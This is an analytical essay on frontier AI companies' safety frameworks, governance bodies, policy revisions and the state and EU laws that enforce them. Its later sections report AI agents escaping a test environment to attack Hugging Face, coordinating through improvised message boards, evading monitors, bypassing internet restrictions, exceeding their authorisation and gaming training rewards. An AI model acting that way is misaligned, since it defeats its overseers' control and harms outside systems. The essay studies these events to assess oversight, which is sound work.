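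The balance of power will shift as the founders leave. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment 450 days later. The trust keeps its right to appoint directors, and ordinary shareholders elect the rest. The trust could therefore be more powerful in ten years than it is now, but that would help little if the most dangerous decisions come sooner.

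OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or earlier. Its nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's board can give up. The nonprofit would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers and the safety committee's contract would remain in force after a listing. Investors will want to know too, so OpenAI may disclose in its prospectus what the committee is entitled to approve.

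### Ethics boards and the Oversight Board model

A company could also create an AI ethics board instead of relying on its directors. Schuett et al. use the term for any group intended to promote a company's ethical behaviour. They examine the choices a company has to make about the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members and resources, how it makes decisions, and whether those decisions bind the company.

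The possible responsibilities include advising directors, overseeing releases, reviewing risk management and hearing from whistleblowers, and they call for different people. Checking whether staff follow procedures is slow work, better suited to auditors than to part-time experts. A board that gives a second opinion on risk assessments can even do harm, because the teams that assess the risk may be less careful if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes.

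Google closed its external advisory council one week after announcing it, because of protests over some of the members. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for three years and then announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. Nine of its eleven members resigned. The board had had time to learn about the company, but its members could do little except resign publicly when management ignored them.

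Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up bodies that can't be sidelined in this way. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms, nobody could remove them without cause, and the company could not take back their funding. They would publish reasoned decisions, some binding and some advisory, and the company would have to respond publicly to both. Meta's Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

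As members of Meta's Oversight Board, the two have an obvious interest in its reputation, though they admit that it is far from perfect. Their proposals on terms and funding are good and would suit Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee just as well. The comparison is weaker for decisions, because Meta must obey the board on whether a particular post stays up but can treat its wider recommendations as advice. A close copy at an AI company could have the final say on restoring one customer's account but only an advisory role in decisions to release a model.

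A body that reviews decisions afterwards would often be too late, because a company can't get a model's weights back once it has published them, whereas Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed. The Oversight Board can also rely on international human rights law as a standard that Meta didn't write, but that law covers free expression at length and has very little on how well a filter must block questions about pathogens. Some reasons for stopping a model, such as a working method for getting past its safeguards, would also be dangerous to publish.

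A duty to respond avoids most of these problems. If OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust objected to a release, the company could be required to answer in writing before going ahead, and to publish the objection and the answer later with the dangerous details removed. Neither body would need new members or legal powers, and the public would learn whether either had ever objected.

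## Changing the framework, making exceptions and legal enforcement

Because a company writes its own framework, it can change or delete nearly any commitment in it. For example, a company that promised to answer its safety committee's objections in writing could delete that promise before the next objection arrived.

Suppose a framework forbids releasing a model until its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, and a new model's safeguards block only 95%. Releasing the model would violate the framework, but the company could comply by lowering the threshold to 95% the day before release. The original rule still has some force if the company needs somebody else's agreement to change it, or has to announce the change early enough for people to object.

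### How Anthropic changes its policy

Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect and records the differences in a changelog.

The two executives who decide on releases therefore can't loosen the rules by themselves. But the trust has no veto over changes, and the public may first hear of a weaker rule on the day it comes into force. Anthropic must record what changed in the changelog but doesn't have to explain why, although it usually does.

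Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023, including four between April and July 2026. Some revisions gave outsiders more power. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Other revisions reduced what the company had to do or disclose.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
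| October 2024 | Extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | The main danger is many people getting past a model's safeguards, not a few employees stealing it |
| July 2026 | Limited fully unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some details are too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |
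| July 2026 | Specified that its threshold for automated AI research is not met if overall progress is steady, even if AI is making that progress much faster than it would otherwise be | The threshold is meant to detect AI progress that keeps accelerating itself |

Each reason is plausible, but the timing of some changes is awkward. Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late before it extended the testing interval. It relaxed the ASL-3 security standard the same month it first used ASL-3 protections. The change to the research threshold directly affects oversight, because Anthropic does not have to arrange an external review of a Risk Report that covers only models below the threshold unless the trust requests one.

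A company that revises a rule just as it begins to apply may be acting in good faith, since people study a rule most closely, and find its mistakes, when they have to follow it. But outsiders can't easily tell this apart from a company weakening a requirement it has failed to meet. Anthropic could reduce the suspicion by applying weaker rules only to models it hasn't started training. It could still correct mistakes, but not in time to help a model that was about to fail the existing rule.

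Other companies have explained less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had weakened without a changelog or a clear justification, such as when Google DeepMind removed the names of its councils. According to AGORA's copy, the Seoul commitments require signatories to explain such changes publicly. But nobody enforces this, and a company could argue that a small edit doesn't change its approach and so needs no explanation.

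### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic made its largest change on 24 February 2026. It had previously described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards (quoted by GovAI), but version 3 dropped this commitment. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but moved some stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry. For instance, it no longer commits on its own to security that could stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model.

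The company's main argument has four steps:

1. The public's safety depends on the combined risk from all AI developers.
2. If a careful developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the careless ones set the pace.
3. The careful developer also loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
4. A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe.

Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't arisen when it wrote the new version, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

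Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It had expected its capability thresholds to be clear, but they turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory studies had finished. Some of the protections it might eventually need also seemed impossible for one company to put in place alone. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had concluded that nobody could currently achieve the highest of their security levels, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined its future requirements so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

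The third step of the main argument is the hardest to accept. It assumes that Anthropic does more good by staying at the forefront than its models do harm, and a company that makes its money from those models is badly placed to judge this. Its rivals can reason the same way. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each continue because they expect the other two to, none of them pauses, even if all three would prefer to pause together.

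Anthropic says governments or other third parties should hold all leading developers to the same standard. GovAI agrees that the collective problem is real, but thinks Anthropic is doing less to get stronger regulation than its own reasoning implies it should. GovAI adds that a pause could have helped by showing that a leading developer took the danger seriously and prompting others to act. A Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release is unlikely to have the same effect.

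Even so, GovAI came to view the new version more favourably after a negative first reaction. It had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought that retaining the promise to pause would have tempted the company to understate risks to avoid pausing. It preferred an honest change with published reasons. It also suggested promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing a model above a certain capability.

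The published reasons don't cover every change. Anthropic's page of past versions has marked-up comparisons for several small revisions but none for version 3.0, which the changelog describes only as a comprehensive rewrite. GovAI therefore had to do its own comparison, and found that radiological and nuclear risks had disappeared from the policy without explanation.

It also found a change to the thresholds for AI research. The old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful aims if the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. The timing looks bad, though Anthropic had already published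 a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covers some of the same issues. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had also been arguing for the change for about a year, so it was not a sudden response to one model.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

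A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that in almost every conversation, Anthropic staff had called the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the revision abandons many previous commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

Karnofsky is right that Anthropic didn't violate its policy by revising it, since it had always reserved the power to do so. But the complaint is that people relied on the commitment to pause. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 because of that commitment can't undo the years they spent there, and the right to revise the policy does little to answer their complaint if staff had described the commitment as firm. The fair conclusion is that Anthropic kept to its written policy but let people trust it further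 than the text justified.

Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a list of planned safety work called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments", which is more modest than the old promise. Anthropic will grade its own progress and try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it. In April 2026 it reported achieving two of the goals and replaced one of them with more detailed ones.

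### Rules that depend on competitors

Anthropic's framework has included an exception based on competitors' behavior from the start, and the exception has become broader. GovAI notes that the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, Anthropic had to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

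Those versions started from strong protections that Anthropic could relax. Version 3 starts from weaker ones and requires more in certain situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
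| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed these competitors' protections, and delay as needed until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

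If Anthropic is level with two competitors, one careful and one careless, its policy doesn't require it to delay. It has no lead, so the duty to delay as the leader doesn't apply. It also doesn't have to delay until it matches the careful competitor, because the other one is careless. Yet the pressure to compromise on safety would be greatest in a close race against a reckless rival. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but this leaves the decision entirely to the company.

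The triggers are also hard to check. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. A company that wants to go ahead can always decide that the evidence about its rivals is not strong enough.

The usual defence of such clauses is that safeguards should be judged by the harm they prevent. If people can already download a rival's model that explains how to make a particular toxin, a filter that blocks the same explanation in Claude prevents little harm and may frustrate legitimate researchers. This argument is convincing for information that is equally easy to get elsewhere, but less so for theft or loss of control. A second poorly guarded model gives thieves another target, and a second model that escapes human control could do damage of its own. The total risk can also become large when several companies each add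 an amount they consider negligible.

OpenAI's clause is closer to Anthropic's older approach, since it lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release. OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's, which limits how far standards can fall in one step, but several companies with the same clause could still take turns lowering their safeguards. The third rule in Anthropic's table encourages stronger safeguards, because one company's better safeguard gives Anthropic a reason to improve. GovAI hopes other companies will copy this rule.

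Anthropic has added a check on its use of comparisons with rivals. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must set out how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

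This gives the trust a power it otherwise lacks, since trustees can refuse approval if they think the comparison is an excuse. However, the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison played a major part. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not before each release, so a model could already be in use when the trustees consider the argument for it.

### What California requires

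When a company weakens a voluntary commitment, outsiders can only criticise it. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, legally requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer is large under the law if it trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

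SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. One is "internal governance practices to ensure implementation", and another is how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't require a risk officer, a safety committee or an auditor. A developer could write that its chief executive makes sure staff follow the procedures, which would be a poor governance practice but would still count as one. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft that would have required annual outside audits, after a delay to let enough auditors enter the field. The legislature removed that requirement before passing the law.

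SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and, if they make a material change, to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The justification requirement fills a gap in Anthropic's own procedure, which doesn't require reasons. But SB 53 is weaker on timing, because a company could change a rule, release a model and explain the change four weeks later. It also sets no standard for the quality of the justification.

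A second rule, which may matter more for governance, prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. A company that claimed to have an independent risk committee that had never met would break this rule even if no model had caused any harm. Exaggerating governance in public is therefore riskier than it used to be.

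Fines depend on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million each, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. The maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law treats as large. The fine alone won't deter a company that expects a new model to earn billions, though the company may care more about a lawsuit that makes its internal emails public.

It isn't certain which document the attorney general would enforce. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If it broke a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, it could argue that the law doesn't require it to follow that policy. The attorney general might reply that the policy counts as a framework under SB 53, which defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Either way,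 the law's ban on misleading statements covers what a developer tells the public, in any document, about managing these risks.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

| Law | Governance requirement | Independent audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that describes internal governance | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Not required | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
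| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar, including practices to make sure the framework is carried out | Every year from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks; the Code of Practice sets out roles and oversight | The Code includes auditors "if available" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company can't rewrite a statute by itself, but legislators can weaken one before it takes effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut the law's maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures.

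New York's Department of Financial Services could make frameworks more specific. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the department can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. It might, for instance, require developers to report who approved each release and whether anyone objected.

Illinois has the strictest requirements for checking developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that developers must also publish material changes to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days. Large developers must pay for an annual independent audit starting in 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers if that is later. The law sets standards for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York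 required such an audit when the Illinois governor signed the law in July 2026.

According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, auditors also can't have a financial interest in the developer. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. This is a large improvement on Anthropic's policy, which includes an annual review but doesn't commit the company to publishing it. However, the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the new audit as a check on compliance with the law's framework requirements, so an auditor would find out whether the right people approved a release but wouldn't have to judge whether their decision was right.

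In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Those that sign the voluntary Code of Practice must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and promise to keep a changelog that explains how and why they changed them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

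### Can a regulator prove a breach?

In an invented example, one company writes in its framework that it "may" suspend the accounts involved if it detects misuse that could lead to mass casualties. Another writes that it "will" suspend them within 24 hours. On Monday, monitoring staff at each company conclude that three accounts are using a model to plan the release of a toxin. Managers at both companies worry about upsetting an important customer, so they leave the accounts open until Friday. The police stop the plot and nobody is hurt.

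Under SB 53, the attorney general has a good case against the company that wrote "will". Staff messages from Monday show that the company knew of the danger, and the account records show that it missed its deadline. Its lawyers might claim that the plot was too amateurish to threaten mass casualties, but they would have to explain why the company's own staff thought otherwise. They might also argue that four days of delay count as a single violation, since SB 53 has no rule for counting violations.

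The same messages and records don't prove that the company that wrote "may" broke its framework, because it had reserved the right to do nothing. The attorney general could look for a misleading statement, such as the company telling customers that it always suspends dangerous users. The attorney general could also argue that a framework full of "may" doesn't meet the law's requirement to describe how the company responds to incidents. This argument seems weak, because deciding case by case is also an approach. The law's incident reporting rules probably wouldn't help either, since most of California's categories of critical safety incident require actual harm.

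Many real clauses fall between the two. If a company had promised to take "appropriate measures", the attorney general would need experts to testify that no reasonable company would have left the accounts open. The attorney general might well win here, but the case would be slower and easier to lose.

The company that wrote "will" could also defend itself by claiming that its executives had changed the word to "may" the previous Sunday and intended to publish the change within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't say whether a change takes effect before it is published. A court would want to see a dated record of the decision, and might doubt one that nobody outside the executive team had seen. The legislature could fix this by making changes take effect only on publication.

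The attorney general can act only after learning of the delay. An employee could report it, with some protection from retaliation, and from 2028 an auditor in Illinois could find it. California's first annual summaries of incidents and employee reports are due from January 2027, but they will be anonymised, so the public won't see which company was involved.

European regulators would have an easier time with the "may" clause, because they don't need to show that the company broke its own promise, and the word "may" in a framework doesn't excuse a company from its legal duties. The Commission could ask whether leaving the accounts open for four days was an adequate way to reduce the risk.

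These laws have barely been tested. California doesn't appear to have announced a fine under SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. The visible effect so far is the separate compliance documents that Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

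### Does liability encourage vaguer promises?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises may be hardest on those that make precise ones. A company that misses its own 24-hour deadline faces a fine, while one that acts just as slowly but promised nothing does not.

So far there is little evidence that companies have weakened their promises for this reason. Separating its voluntary policy from its legal framework would limit Anthropic's liability, but there is an innocent explanation, since California defines catastrophic risk more broadly than Anthropic does. Anthropic's stated reasons for version 3 were competition and uncertain science. xAI changed its emergency steps from "would" to "may" in August 2025, a month before SB 53 became law. The law therefore can't be the whole explanation, although xAI's lawyers may have expected it to pass.

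The fines may also be too small to change much. A company that gains customers or staff by making firm promises could reasonably accept the risk of paying $1 million. If legislators raised the fines without saying more about what a framework must contain, companies would have more reason to make vague promises, because only precise ones would expose them to the larger fines.

Lawmakers could avoid this by setting a minimum that doesn't depend on what a company volunteers. They could require every large developer to name the person who accepts the risk of each release, record objections and keep the records for an auditor.

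They could also have someone judge whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois audits won't do this, so a company with a vague framework could pass every year. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a federal bill drafted in July, goes further and would require licensed outside bodies to assess the "adequacy" of the largest developers' frameworks and governance practices. A company could not satisfy such an assessor by promising very little, but the assessor would need scarce expertise that a compliance auditor can do without.

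### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The accord's governance commitments go further than California's SB 53, which requires neither an auditor nor a board committee. But the accord sets no consequences for a company that ignores it. A signatory could appoint a committee that meets once a year, or hire an auditor to check something trivial, and it would be hard to show a breach. OpenAI already counts its contracts with outside evaluators towards the accord, though none of those contracts provides for a compliance audit.

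The companies could give the accord legal force without waiting for Congress by writing its commitments into the frameworks they publish under SB 53. If OpenAI's framework said that an external auditor would check its compliance every year and report to a board committee, California's attorney general could fine OpenAI if that didn't happen. Signatories that mean to keep these promises would lose little by adding them. Any that refused would have to explain why they made the promises only where nobody could enforce them.

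## Whether companies followed their frameworks

No court or regulator appears to have ruled that a developer broke its own framework. The evidence of compliance or breach comes from a handful of releases and accidents, and the companies supplied most of it. To judge each case, a reader needs to know which clause applied, what happened and who made the decision. The clause is usually easy to find, but the companies rarely say who decided.

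### Grok 4 without a model card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Its best defence against SaferAI's criticism is that its loosely worded February draft didn't apply to models already in development.

That defence works only because xAI missed its own deadline for a revised framework, around 10 May, two months before Grok 4 came out. If xAI had met the deadline, Grok 4 would have launched under a finished framework, and critics would have had firmer text to cite. Missing the deadline is also the only failure in this case that doesn't depend on how one interprets the draft.

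It isn't publicly known who at xAI decided to release the model without a card, or whether anyone objected. xAI was still planning to designate risk owners, so outsiders can't tell from its draft who should have raised the problem.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had tracked the Seoul commitments, alleged that the release violated OpenAI's framework and California's SB 53 (Fortune, 2026).

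The disputed clause requires special safeguards for models with high cyber capability, in case they act deceptively, sabotage safety research or hide what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework, because High capability in cybersecurity isn't enough by itself to require them. It conceded that the wording is "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

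OpenAI broke its framework if The Midas Project's reading is right, even if the model never harmed anyone, but not if its own reading is right. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its interpretation with the model instead of waiting for an accusation. But it resolved the ambiguity in its own favour when the clause might have delayed a product, and did so in a report on one model, where a reader of the framework would not see it.

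SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify material changes to its framework. The attorney general could argue that OpenAI's clarification narrowed its duties enough to be a material change, and OpenAI would presumably answer that explaining a clause doesn't change it. The clause's ambiguity also helps OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public, since the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. The claim against OpenAI is still an allegation, which the company denies. It isn't clear who at OpenAI decided how to read the clause, or whether the Safety Advisory Group agreed.

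### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

There is much more evidence about the July 2026 incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is most informative about governance where it covers the weeks before the attack.

In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board to exchange notes with other agents, and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that agents there were also using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

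On 5 July, after an internal service crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents regained internet access on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't realise this for another week. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, and OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

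Part of the failure was that information didn't reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. On 27 June, responders knew about a message board, but OpenAI writes that in early July neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to those leaders. Leaders who had not been told about the board could not weigh it as evidence for a longer shutdown.

It is harder to show that any of this broke the Preparedness Framework. Version 2 deals mainly with models that OpenAI plans to release, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal research prototype. The framework also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, but OpenAI later said that the first model it had designated at that level was Astra, which wasn't involved in the attack. OpenAI may therefore have followed its framework throughout. If so, the framework was too narrow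 to prevent the attack.

OpenAI already had an incident response plan in May. After the attack, it announced that it would add a procedure for models that act against their developers' intentions and "clarify decision rights" over matters such as pausing work, isolating systems and approving a restart. A company has little reason to clarify these rights if everyone already knows who holds them, so the on-call staff in June may not have been sure who could order a stop or what would justify one.

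The new procedure is much closer to a working mechanism. In June, the evaluation carried on unless somebody found a reason to stop it. Now, when OpenAI's monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been useful, but the June alert came two weeks before the breach and didn't prevent it, so how staff respond to an alert matters as much as the monitoring.

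### Astra and the August pauses

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer.

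Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stronger security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

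| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the evaluation continue | On-call response staff advised it |
| 7 July | Resumed cyber evaluations after repairs | Not stated |
| After the attack | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Not stated |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that lacked the stronger controls | Not stated |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest training run | Not stated |
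| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient | Not stated |

The pause of 7 August is the best evidence that a written threshold affected what OpenAI did. The framework requires safeguards during development when a model "reaches" Critical. OpenAI paused when it could no longer rule this out, more than three weeks before it confirmed the designation. This was stricter than the wording required. OpenAI cited the framework as its reason, and nobody had reported any harm from Astra.

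The two-week pause is weaker evidence. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the attack and the early results on Astra, but on 1 September it described this pause as a response to the attack. No clause in the framework required the pause. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed a broader approach than the framework provided, which suggests its managers improvised at least part of their response.

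The only decision-makers OpenAI's published account identifies, even by role, are the on-call staff who let the evaluation continue. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and leadership makes the final decision. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release. OpenAI writes that its investigation and repairs went through its "established safety governance processes" and describes the group and the committee in general terms, but it doesn't say what either recommended. Outsiders can't tell whether the advisers proposed the August pauses, only heard about them, or wanted longer ones.

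It is also unclear who accepted the risk that remained when Astra launched. In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Monitoring is one of the main safeguards OpenAI relies on, and Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that the lack of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

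None of this proves that the release was a mistake or a breach, because OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient and the framework sets no limit that would show they were insufficient.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended the run, then announced that it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. There is no published record of the decision, so its cause is uncertain.

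OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. The condition is sensible, but only OpenAI decides whether it has been met. By mid-November, OpenAI had arranged for METR to look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, so training on that scale had probably resumed or was about to. OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed who ordered the September pause or who had the authority to end it.

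On 28 September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

This looks like the result a framework should produce, because testers found a problem and the company gave up a launch before the public was exposed to it. The decision may have been made by the chief executive, with or without the Safety Advisory Group's advice, or by the nonprofit's committee, which had already requested two delays by May. If the committee insisted on the decision against management's wishes, the case would be strong evidence that OpenAI's oversight works. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so a company with no safety committee might have held it back too.

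### Anthropic's pauses

The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July took place in an outside organisation's test environment, which was mistakenly connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments to train unreleased models. By 31 August, it had resumed most of this training, but some environments still needed manual review.

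Anthropic doesn't say who ordered these pauses or attribute them to any clause of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February, five months before the disclosures, it had dropped its unilateral promise to pause, but it paused some training anyway. The pauses were short and partial, so they don't show that Anthropic would hold back a whole model for a year, which the old promise might have required.

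Like OpenAI, Anthropic openly acknowledged what had gone wrong. It had relied largely on people configuring the test environment correctly, with too few safeguards in case they made a mistake. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the transcripts afterwards. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic said its audits before release had given no sign of misalignment this severe.

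Two earlier decisions are more informative about the company's habits. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. In April, it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system. Staff flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and restored those only after fixing them. Both decisions came before the July disclosures, so embarrassment about those incidents can't explain them. But this account comes from Anthropic, which doesn't link either decision to a governance body.

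Anthropic also found that staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in training for longer. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar error on 27 June when they dismissed a warning. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings. A framework could go further by requiring a second person, from outside the team that wants to continue, to approve any dismissal of a serious warning.

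### What outsiders could investigate

OpenAI let three outsiders, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), lists the seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI, all of which concern the models and the test.

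| Within scope | Outside scope |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what instructions they had | Whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective |
| The sequence of the agents' main actions | How far the security breach extended |
| The agents' reasoning, cooperation and attempts at concealment | OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs |
| Whether the design of the test contributed | Whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it arose in training |

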